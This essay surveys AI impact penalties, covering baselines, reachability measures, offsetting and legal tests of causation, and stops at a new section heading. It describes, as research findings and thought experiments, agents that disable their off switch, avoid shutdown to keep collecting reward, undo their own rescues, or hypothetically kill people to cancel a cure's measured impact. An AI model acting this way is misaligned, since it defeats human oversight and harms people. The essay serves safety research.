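# Separating intended consequences from side effects in AI impact penalties

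## What an impact penalty is and why it needs to tell effects apart

An impact penalty is a deduction from an artificial agent's reward that grows with the amount by which the agent changes the world. The reward is a number that the agent acts to maximise. Its designer might add points for finishing a task and subtract points for each minute of delay. Designers can usually specify the task, but they have far more trouble listing everything the agent should leave alone while it works, since the list would include vases, wall sockets, other people's files and many things nobody would think of in advance. The impact penalty replaces the list with a general rule that the agent loses points for disturbing things.

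The rule conflicts with the task, because a task is a request to change something. Someone who asks for a cure for a disease wants the patients to live, so a penalty for each surviving patient works against the request. The penalty therefore has to separate changes that belong to the task from those that do not. It has to do so without a full account of human values, since a designer who had one could put it straight into the reward and would need no penalty. Law and moral philosophy already draw roughly similar distinctions. Courts limit liability to harms that are closely enough connected to the act, or that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and moral philosophers distinguish what someone intends from what they only foresee. It is not obvious that any of these distinctions would still work as a formula.

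### Origins

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) addresses the danger of giving simple goals to powerful machines. A powerful AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet. Designers can add safety clauses, but a more powerful machine needs more of them. The paper instead proposes the utility function U = u − μR, in which u scores the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have an upper bound that the AI could easily come close to, and R to have no upper bound, so that no gain on the task could outweigh an enormous impact. Later papers usually date the work to 2017, when a public version appeared.

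In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea to machine-learning researchers as an "impact regularizer". They gave two reasons for addressing side effects in general instead of task by task. First, knocking over furniture is bad for almost any job, so one solution might serve many robots. Second, people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so an arbitrary disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated page on a reference site about AI alignment, expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that a machine could learn, whereas a list of bad effects has none. The page also gives examples that make this hope look doubtful.

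*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight in an earlier penalty with one that adjusts while the system runs.

The problem has become practical now that people give AI agents access to their real files, mail and records. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, reported that along with the syllabus, Claude had deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes, all of which were later restored from Dropbox. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran frontier coding agents on 150 tasks chosen because they provoke this kind of harm. The agents completed about 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing that harm.

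### The formula and its parts

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the impact term into two choices that a designer can make separately. The result is the general form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, used to compare most of the proposals in the literature:

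reward = task reward − λ × distance(actual state, baseline state)

The actual state is the state of the world after the agent acts. The baseline is the state the penalty compares it with. The distance is a number that measures how much the two states differ, and λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how many points the agent loses per unit of distance.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts work together. A robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands in the straight path. The robot gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for every second it takes. The straight path takes 4 seconds and breaks the vase, and the path around it takes 6. Without a penalty, the robot scores 6 by breaking the vase and 4 by going around it, so it breaks the vase. Now suppose the baseline is the room as it would have been if the robot had stayed put, and the distance is the number of objects, not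 counting the robot, whose condition differs from that baseline. The straight path changes one object, so it scores 6 − λ, while the path around changes none and still scores 4. If λ is above 2, the robot scores higher by going around the vase, even though the designer never mentioned vases.

Each part of the penalty requires a choice. The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent with this baseline would resist every change in its surroundings, whoever caused it. If a person smashes the vase herself, the robot loses points unless it stops her. An inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. She would have smashed the vase anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for it. Armstrong and Levinstein used a version in which the AI is never turned on. To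 give that event a real probability, they imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. "Doing nothing" is less clear in the middle of a task. A robot that suddenly lets go of a heavy box is hardly passive, and an AI that does nothing while driving a car will probably crash it. Other baselines restart the comparison at every step, which changes what the agent gains by undoing its effects.

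To measure the distance, the designer must choose what to count. A spinning fan is either constant or constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the world. At the level of physics, the twitch of a thumb eventually nudges every atom within reach. A measure that fine would give every action the same maximal impact, so the penalty would have no influence on which action the agent picks. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggested using millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing the AI for how far it shifts their probabilities. Krakovna and colleagues measured lost options instead. Their relative reachability is the average loss, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent can get from its current state to each other possible state. Breaking a vase, for example,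 puts every future with that vase intact out of reach. Both approaches measure the amount of change, and neither distinguishes wanted changes from unwanted ones unless the designer builds in something more.

The designer still has to choose λ, the weight on the penalty. Suppose a kitchen robot earns 10 points for an omelette, which requires breaking three eggs. On the same object-counting measure, the omelette scores 10 − 3λ, so the robot will cook only if λ is below about 3.3. A value between 2 and 3.3 spares the vase and still lets the robot make the omelette. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the usable range may be very narrow, or may not exist. A designer who starts with a huge weight and lowers it cautiously could pass a million settings at which the AI does nothing, then reach a dangerous one at the next step.

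### Offsetting

An agent under an impact penalty can keep its measured impact low either by causing less disturbance or by offsetting, which means undoing or cancelling the effects of its own actions.

Krakovna and colleagues built a toy world in which an impact penalty can lead an agent to undo its own work. A vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The penalty compares the result with an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The vase breaks in that baseline, so the agent keeps being penalized while the rescued vase stays intact. Since it already has its reward, its best remaining move is to put the vase back on the belt.

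Lindner and colleagues traced this to how designers ordinarily specify rewards. A designer rewards the sign that the task is complete, here the removal of the vase, but not the consequences that made the task worth doing, because except in simple tasks there are too many to list. Those consequences get a reward of zero, which the penalty then makes negative.

A good penalty may need to give some incentive to offset, because some offsetting is desirable. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may blow in and knock something over. Closing the door is a form of offsetting, and everyone would want the agent to do it. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that she had first treated offsetting as simply bad but had since changed her mind. Lindner and colleagues distinguish this case from the vase rescue by how each effect relates to the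 task. The open door was instrumental to the shopping, while the unbroken vase is a consequence of completing the rescue. If that is right, deciding whether an agent should undo an effect requires knowing how the effect relates to the task.

### Four test cases

The examples on the Arbital page make the same point with higher stakes, and they have become standard tests for any proposed line.

| Case | Task | What follows | How it ought to count |
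|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cure | Cure cancer | Patients notice that they are well, world population rises, hospital income falls | Low |
| Pink cars | Paint all cars pink | Owners notice the colour and wonder what happened | Low |
| Replicating paint | Paint all cars pink | The paint consists of microscopic machines that go on copying themselves and eat bystanders | High |
| Nuclear plant | Shut down a nuclear power plant | The plant releases radioactivity | High |

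Few people will disagree with the last column, but it is hard to say what the two "low" rows share that the two "high" rows lack.

An impact penalty cannot tell these effects apart by size. A rise in world population is, on most ways of counting, a far larger change than a leak from one power station. In Arbital's extreme example, an AI whose work makes some later catastrophe less likely has altered the future of whole galaxies, and even that should count as low impact. Asking only whether an effect came about through the completed task doesn't help either, because the owners' surprise and the swarm both come from the new paint on the cars.

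### The dilemma

Suppose first that the penalty counts everything. Let a cancer cure be worth T points and let it keep N people alive each year who would have died under the inaction baseline. Curing cancer then scores T − λN. Curing cancer and then killing N other people scores T, provided that the killings have no other effect on the measure. The second plan scores higher for every positive λ, and the gap grows as λ increases. Arbital describes this case, in which an AI holds the annual death statistics constant after its own cure, and a milder one in which the AI interferes with people's eyesight so that they cannot see their pink cars. The inaction baseline does not prevent this, because the patients die if the agent does nothing.

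Exempting everything that follows from the task's success would exempt large side effects along with the intended consequences. The agent would no longer be penalized when patients live or owners stare at their pink cars. But the replicating paint is what makes the cars pink, so everything it does next also follows from the task's success and would be exempt. The agent would even have a reason to route large effects through the completed task to avoid the penalty.

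Exempting only the good consequences would get every row of the table right, but it would require the designer to specify which consequences are good, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. According to Arbital, the boundary between an okay change and a bad one is "value-laden", and a designer who can draw it no longer needs the simplicity of low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein had already acknowledged that people want low negative impact, but that nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time.

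This last option is less troubling than the other two. Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful impact measure free of all human values is probably impossible, and that she did not think this freedom mattered so much. A designer could use some information about preferences to choose the variables or their weights, and still get a reward function that is easier for people to read. Lindner and colleagues give an example that shows why it is hard to do without such information. An AI runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It prefers a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, since a high enough value just closes the plant. It is unclear how much information is enough. Krakovna granted that the good consequences of success, which are the ones at issue in the cancer case, are difficult to specify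 and hard to separate from side effects, and she called this an open problem.

### Four classes of effect

An effect can relate to a task in several ways, which the pink cars example illustrates. The principal is the person or organisation that sets the task. The goal variable is the feature of the world that the task asks the agent to change, here the colour of the cars, and the goal is that they turn pink. A means is an effect the agent brings about because it helps to achieve the goal. For example, the agent wheels the cars into a shed and tapes over their windows. A goal-entailed effect is a consequence of achieving the goal that occurs in every ordinary way of achieving it. Owners will see pink cars whether the agent uses a brush or a spray gun. A side effect is an effect of the agent's action that is not the goal, a means to it, or entailed by it. Overspray on a neighbour's hedge is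 a side effect, and so is the spread of the replicating paint, because ordinary paint would turn the cars pink without spreading.

Other writers define side effects differently. Krakovna, speaking on AXRP, defines a side effect as any impact that is unnecessary for the objective. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. Their definition suits a survey of things that go wrong, but it requires a judgment of what people want and a way to tell what the agent intends, and the penalty's designer has neither. The fourfold division doesn't require judging what people want. It describes how an effect relates to the task and leaves open whether to penalize it.

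That separation matters because means and goal-entailed effects can be harmful, and side effects can be welcome. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without appending the same material again on a second run. The agent meets the last condition by emptying the source file. The user loses the file's contents, but the loss is a means, since an empty file leaves nothing to append. (On Krakovna's definition it would be a side effect, because the agent had other ways to do the job.) Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, the splashing comes with every ordinary way of arriving and is goal-entailed, but the pedestrians still get wet. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a costless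 way to capture carbon dioxide while doing something else, a welcome side effect that a plain impact penalty would discourage.

The definition of a means uses the word "because", so whether an effect counts as a means depends on how the agent came to choose its action, which an observer cannot tell from the outcome alone. The definition of a goal-entailed effect uses the word "ordinary", which assumes that there is some set of normal ways to do a job. Arbital similarly suggested that most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice and only a few lead to a swarm, then asked whether anyone could define "most" rigorously.

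Writers disagree about how to separate intended effects from side effects, and some doubt that the penalty needs a separate test at all. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2018 that a well-chosen baseline, distance measure and λ are enough, because the reward for making an omelette then outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the reward for saving a few seconds does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. A second position borrows from the law and penalizes the agent only for effects that it could reasonably have foreseen and of which its action was a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the outcome for the agent to be held responsible. A third uses the moral distinction between intending and foreseeing, exempting effects that the agent aims at, as goals or as means, and penalizing those it merely expects. A fourth exempts the effects that the principal has permitted.

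## The view that a well-designed penalty needs no such distinction

Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind, and Alexander Turner, who developed a closely related measure, used two separate terms, a task reward and a penalty. The task reward encodes what the designer knows about the wanted changes. The penalty uses no list of protected objects, no model of human preferences and no information about the task. If Krakovna and colleagues are right that the penalty's weight, λ, then separates the effects the task needs from side effects, nobody has to label the eggs in an omelette as a means or the vase on the floor as a side effect.

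There are good reasons to want a penalty that works without this distinction. Flat prohibitions are too rigid. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette even if someone wanted one. Whitelists and questions to an operator are more flexible, but someone has to write the list or answer the questions. Turner gave another reason, though he has since dropped the list of criteria it came from. Designers want an impact penalty as insurance in case the agent has learned the wrong values, and if the penalty also relies on learned values, one mistake can make both fail. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* expresses a related hope that, although it may be hard to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, it may be easier to make sure that the right goal remains achievable.

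To illustrate why a penalty probably needs some information about values, Krakovna recounted on AXRP an example from Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the loss matters if the water is special in some way, and only information about people's preferences separates the two cases. She wasn't sure how much she liked the example, but she accepted the general point. The view to test is therefore the modest claim that a little general information about what people value is enough, and that nobody needs to work out how each effect relates to the task.

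### Three baselines and what agents did under them

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, small boards of squares where a simulated agent moves one step at a time. One board is a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has the unrelated job of reaching a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call it interference when an agent stops a change that would have happened without the agent. Another board is the one from the discussion of offsetting, where the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt.

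The table gives results for one distance measure, relative reachability, in the version that also counts how long it takes to reach a state.

| Baseline | Comparison state | Sushi board | Vase board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Takes the sushi off the belt | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe |
| Inaction | The world now, had the agent done nothing from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
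| Stepwise inaction | The world now, had the agent skipped only its last action | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe |

The starting-state baseline made the agent prevent the meal, because an eaten dish counts as a deviation. The inaction baseline removed that incentive but led the agent to offset its own rescue. This baseline resembles the legal test of whether something would have happened but for the defendant's act.

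Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward. From then on, the vase is safe in both the actual state and the baseline state, so the agent gains nothing by returning it. But this baseline misses delayed effects. An agent that places a vase on a belt isn't penalized at the time, because the vase is still whole, or when the vase breaks, because by then it would have broken without the agent's latest action. Designers fix this with inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows from each of the two states if the agent does nothing more. The vase breaks in only one simulation, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase down.

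These results depend on how Krakovna and colleagues chose λ. For every penalty and board, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure that represented the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. The experiments therefore show that some λ sorts the effects correctly on these boards, but not that a designer could find it without already knowing which behaviour was right.

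The baseline can also require knowledge of the task. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash and spill any coffee in the car, so an agent under the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested replacing "do nothing" with something like "follow the road", but noted that such a default is hard to define independently of the task.

### Measuring distance by lost options

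The simplest way to measure distance is by how hard it would be for the agent to return the world to the baseline state. On that measure, every irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed why this is a problem, using a board where a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where it can. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. Since both routes got the same penalty, the agent took the quicker one and pushed the box into the corner under every baseline.

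Relative reachability avoids this by looking at all the states the agent might want to reach. Write R(x; s) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. The value is 1 if the agent is already there, less for every step it needs, and 0 if s is out of reach. The distance is the average, over all states s, of

max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

If travel time is ignored, a room with two vases has four states: both whole, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. All four are reachable at first. Breaking the left vase makes two of them unreachable, so the distance is 2/4. Breaking both leaves only one reachable, so the distance is 3/4. On the box board, agents penalized with this measure took the longer route.

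Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli replaced states with goals. Their attainable utility preservation compares how well the agent could do on each of a set of reward functions, which can be arbitrary, from the actual state and from the baseline. The distance is the average difference, with gains in ability counting as much as losses. Counting gains mattered on a board where the agent could disable its own off switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out a drawback, which is that penalizing every difference also penalizes improvements.

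In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to derive such a measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent receives a bonus for how well it could carry out a next task, drawn at random from all possible goal states. This bonus alone would give the agent a reason to take food away from people, since a future task might involve the food. They therefore place an imaginary second agent in the baseline state and give credit for a future task only when both agents have finished it. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one n′, the credit is γ raised to the larger of the two, where γ is slightly below 1, so the agent gains nothing by being better placed than it would have been by default. In deterministic environments, the incentives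 are the same as under relative reachability, and they prove that an agent with no task would do best by following the baseline.

On the sushi board, agents without the baseline interfered once per episode, and agents with it never did. Among agents that used a neural network to approximate the bonus, adding the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. On the largest puzzle, agents with no bonus caused three side effects per episode, and agents with the approximate version caused about one. The researchers gave the bonus the largest weight that still let the agent finish its task. Unlike the rule in the earlier experiments, this one doesn't require knowing which side effects are bad.

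All these measures concern what the *agent* could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the futures they protect are the agent's own options. A vase on another continent hardly affects those options.

Armstrong found that an agent can exploit this. He called an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and the penalty tracks changes in how quickly it could reach a red one. The direct route takes 8 steps but passes close to the red button, which changes that ability a good deal. A 46-step detour incurs a smaller penalty but delays the reward. The robot does better than on either route if it can temporarily switch off its own ability to move south. It incurs one penalty for doing so, then walks straight to the blue button with no further penalty,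 because its access to the red button no longer changes along the way. The robot was not trying to reach the red button anyway, so the restriction changes what it could do without changing its effect on its surroundings. Armstrong showed that the starting-state and inaction baselines have the same weakness.

A designer can formally restore consistency by including the disabled movement in the description of the world. The agent's reward then depends on whether it has disabled itself, which is not really what people meant by impact.

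### Delayed effects and the return of offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in their earlier paper but recommended against it in 2020. Their reason was the shopping trip example, in which wind through an open front door knocks over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to turn back. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house the agent never left, where the vase is whole, so the agent lowers its penalty by closing the door.

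The same problem arises, with higher stakes, when an agent has to drive along a straight road and a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps rolling unless the agent acts. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it first accelerates. By the time it nears the crossing, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty. Braking may even add to the penalty, because it departs from that default. Under the inaction baseline, the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

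The stepwise baseline leaves out everything the agent did before its latest action, so it removes the unwanted motive for putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but also the useful motive for closing the door or braking. Krakovna concluded that whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the objective. The vase's safety is part of the objective, while the open door is a side effect. None of the three baselines includes that information.

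This is a large concession from researchers who hoped to do without the distinction. Krakovna proposed putting the information into the task reward. Designers would use the inaction baseline, let the agent offset whatever it likes, and reward it for every state in which the task remains solved. She argued that this is reasonable to expect of designers, who already have to specify what the agent should do.

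### The arithmetic of keeping a vase safe

Suppose the agent earns a single reward of 1 for lifting the vase off the belt. It then incurs a penalty of λ for each step on which the vase is whole but would have been broken in the baseline. If n such steps remain, leaving the vase safe scores 1 − λn. Putting it back so that it breaks after only k of those steps scores 1 − λk. Since k is smaller than n, returning the vase scores higher for every positive λ, provided the move itself doesn't lower the score. With n = 15, k = 3 and λ = 0.1, keeping the vase safe scores −0.5 and returning it scores 0.7. With λ = 0.001, the scores are 0.985 and 0.997.

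If the agent receives a reward of r for each step on which the vase is safe, instead of a single reward, keeping it safe scores n(r − λ) and returning it scores k(r − λ). Keeping it safe scores higher whenever r is greater than λ. With r = 0.15 and λ = 0.1, the scores are 0.75 and 0.15. If r is below λ, both scores are negative and the agent does better not to rescue the vase.

The repeated reward solves the vase problem, and the designer only has to specify what a completed task looks like. For cases where even that is too hard, Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, so that the new baseline starts with the vase already rescued.

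However, the reward protects only the goal variable, which here is the condition of the vase. Suppose an agent keeps N patients cured and receives a reward of r per patient per year. The penalty subtracts λ for each patient whose health differs from the inaction baseline, and λ for each death by which the annual total differs from that baseline. Keeping everyone cured scores N(r − 2λ). If the agent also returns the number of deaths to its old level, by letting N other people die in ways that the measure does not otherwise register, it scores N(r − λ). This gain of λN does not depend on r, so a larger reward gives the agent more reason to keep its patients cured but does not discourage it from offsetting the deaths it prevented.

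The designer could add rewards for the lower death rate, the families' relief and every further consequence of the cure, but this would create another long list of the kind the penalty was supposed to replace.

A defender might blame the crudeness of the measure. If it counted every person separately, the N new deaths would add λN to the penalty and cancel the gain. This is true, but finer measures also count many changes that nobody cares about. In an online discussion titled *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna ranked this as her greatest concern, because heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules would probably dominate a value-free measure in the real world. A defender might instead count only lost options, since keeping a patient alive closes off few futures. But a cure does close off some, such as those in which the cancer wards stay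 busy, and agents under measures of this kind disabled their off switch.

Lindner and colleagues raised three more objections to rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays solved. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue the solved state despite its harmful side effects. Many tasks have no solved state, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit. And an agent that continues to collect rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the problem of offsetting remained unsolved and that designers needed a new baseline that would permit desirable offsetting and prevent the undesirable kind.

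### Letting a chosen effect through

Armstrong and Levinstein had taken the opposite approach. They thought that people are much better able to define the one good effect they want than the bad ones, so they looked for ways to keep the penalty from blocking that effect.

The simplest approach leaves the AI's output message out of the comparison. The penalty then covers the AI's influence on the world by every route except the message, which can still be dangerous.

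They also described a more selective method for an AI that gives investment advice. Its owners commit to announcing that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold a year later. The penalty compares two worlds in which they make this announcement. In one, the AI gave the advice. In the other, the AI was never on, a random message replaced its advice, and the owners got rich by luck. The effects of their wealth occur in both worlds, so the AI is not penalized for them and gains nothing by cancelling them. If the AI also escaped and took over the stock exchange, that would still count as a difference between the worlds.

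This handles the death-rate problem better than a repeated reward does, but it works only for successes that luck could have produced. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and a random choice has a one in a thousand chance of being the best, but a random message is far less likely to cure cancer.

For effects that would not happen by luck, they imagined two AIs, Alice and Bob, aiming a laser at an asteroid on its way to Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other. Each is required to have a low impact only if the other is switched off, in which case the laser would miss whatever coordinate it was given. In fact both are on, and the laser hits. The arrangement fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other.

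In each of these schemes, people pick out the wanted effect before the AI starts. They need far less than a full account of human values to do this, but they do need to know something about the task.

### Where the programme stands

Most of the favourable results come from small boards. Lindner and colleagues credit Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli with extending attainable utility to more complex environments. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die and a small disturbance can spread across the board. They found that a very simple impact penalty produced safe behaviour only in limited scenarios. They measured side effects with a rule of thumb suited to their game, and noted that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility.

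The core of the literature is several years old. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) takes its examples of work on side effects from papers dated 2017 to 2020. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly studied side effects at evaluation time, checking whether an agent takes or recognizes risky actions rather than building a penalty into its reward.

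One recent experiment did use a penalty of the original kind. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, modelled their gridworlds on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a goal square, and was subject to an attainable-utility penalty with a stepwise baseline. On the four boards with a trapped person, it rescued the person in at most 0.3% of episodes. On one of those boards, an agent without the penalty had done so in 98.7% of episodes, because the vat stood in its way. The penalty worked as its designers intended, since smashing a vat is not necessary for reaching a goal square. When Tong and colleagues added a term for the trapped person's situation, the agent rescued the person in more than 99% of episodes on all four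 boards.

Other recent papers keep the formula but no longer penalize change itself. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the rate at which an action causes harm compared with a reference action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the attainable-utility formula to language-model agents, replacing the agent's abilities with scores from a group of overseers. With a penalty on harm, the designer does not have to sort effects by their relation to the task, but someone has to define harm, which requires the knowledge of values that the original programme was meant to avoid needing.

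Even then, the penalty can make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents whose favours for one team can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share of risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the teams that asked for help fell by the same amount.

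## The view that legal causation and foreseeability draw the line

Courts have long had to decide which of an act's many effects to hold against the person who acted. Criminal law and tort law, which covers compensation for civil wrongs such as careless driving, both do this in two steps. The court first asks whether the act was a cause-in-fact of the harm, meaning a condition that actually contributed to it. This test is too broad on its own. Knobe and Shapiro point out in *Proximate Cause Explained* that a doctor who delivers a baby plays some causal part in a poisoning that the baby commits decades later as an adult. The court therefore also asks whether the act was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to ground responsibility, which the delivery was not.

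An impact penalty could copy this procedure by first finding the consequences that the agent's action contributed to, then discarding those that are too remote. This is appealing because judges and juries apply these tests to accidents nobody had listed in advance, without agreeing on everything that people value.

### Two tests for cause-in-fact

The usual test for cause-in-fact is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. An inaction baseline applies the same test to the whole world.

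The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than were needed to produce it. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough, neither is a but-for cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which handles such cases better. One of the fires, together with dry timber, air and the absence of a fire brigade, is enough to destroy the house. Without that fire, the remaining conditions in the set would not be enough, so the fire is a cause. The same is true of the other fire.

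The NESS test also handles pre-emption, where one cause takes effect before another can. Pisano, Prakken and Sartor (2026), in *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation*, give the example of a man who shoots a sleeping victim and a second man who then shoots the body, thinking the victim is still alive. Either shot alone would have killed the victim. But the second shot could kill only a living person, and the victim was already dead, so only the first shot belongs to a set of conditions that was actually sufficient for the death.

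Pisano and colleagues turned the NESS test into a program. They write causal knowledge as rules that hold unless something defeats them, then check whether removing a candidate cause breaks some explanation of the outcome. In their simplified version of *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, an English asbestos case, a man works for three companies, and exposure at any two of them is enough to give him cancer. Without his exposure at the first company, he would still fall ill, so that exposure is not a but-for cause. But removing it breaks the explanation that combines his exposures at the first and second companies, so it is a NESS cause. By the same argument, so are the other two exposures.

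### Two agents that cover for each other

The difference matters when more than one agent is acting. Suppose agent A is assigned to delete archive 1 and agent B to delete archive 2, and each has a standing instruction to do the other's job if the other doesn't. Both carry out their tasks. If A had done nothing, B would have deleted both archives, so the outcome is the same as it would have been without A, and A's impact is zero. By the same reasoning, B's impact is also zero. Neither agent is penalized for the loss of the two archives, whatever the value of λ.

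Under the NESS test, each agent caused one deletion. A's command, together with a working disk and permission to write to it, was enough to delete archive 1, and B's backup routine for that archive never ran. If both agents had sent the same command at the same instant, both would count as causes of the single deletion.

A designer who controls both agents could also fix this by using a baseline in which neither acts, but that doesn't help if the backup is another company's agent or a person. However, the NESS test requires a model of which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes, whereas an inaction baseline requires only a prediction of what would have happened.

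Omissions are also a problem, because an agent that does nothing matches the inaction baseline exactly and is never penalized. Similarly, the common law rarely holds people liable for failing to act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists exceptions for people who have a special status, such as parents, who have undertaken to help, or who caused the danger. The exception for causing danger would fix the self-driving car case, in which the stepwise baseline gave the car no reason to brake for a pedestrian once it was moving. The car created the danger by accelerating, so it would be penalized for failing to brake.

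### Foreseeable harms

Proximate cause has no equally clear test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual formulas, including that the cause must not be remote, that the route to the harm must not be freakish, and that the harm must be foreseeable. It notes that courts treat these as synonyms although they give different results.

Foreseeability has become the most prominent of them. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo held for the majority that the railroad owed a duty of care only to people within the foreseeable zone of danger, and that Palsgraf was outside it (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else and that foreseeability belongs under proximate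 cause, where a jury can weigh it. American courts still disagree about where it belongs.

The leading case in the Commonwealth is *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding at a wharf eventually set it alight. The trial judge accepted that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. On appeal, the Privy Council held that the operators were liable only for foreseeable kinds of damage, and therefore not for the fire, even though it followed directly from the spill.

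The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, expresses a similar idea without using the word "foreseeability". Section 29 limits liability to harms that "result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (wrongful under tort law). Lawyers call this the scope-of-risk test.

Foreseeability gives impact penalties a way to distinguish between actions, which all have the same enormous impact at the level of atoms. Suppose a robot waves its arm, and months later this leads to a storm over Dhaka that would otherwise have missed the city. A measure based on outcomes would count the storm as part of the robot's impact. But when the robot moved, the best available forecast gave a 3% chance of a storm whether it waved or not, so its impact was zero on a measure that compares forecasts. Opening a dam above the city would score high on that measure because it would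 greatly change the forecast for the city. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to penalize shifts in the probabilities of coarse variables was already a foreseeability test in this sense.

A comparison of forecasts still needs a baseline. Pisano and colleagues describe a view on which a cause matters legally only if it made the harm more likely, as judged beforehand. Someone sends a parcel by rail, the train crashes, and the parcel would have arrived safely by road. The sender is not liable on this view, because rail was expected to be safer than road. But the sender did raise the risk compared with not sending the parcel at all.

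### Wright's three limits

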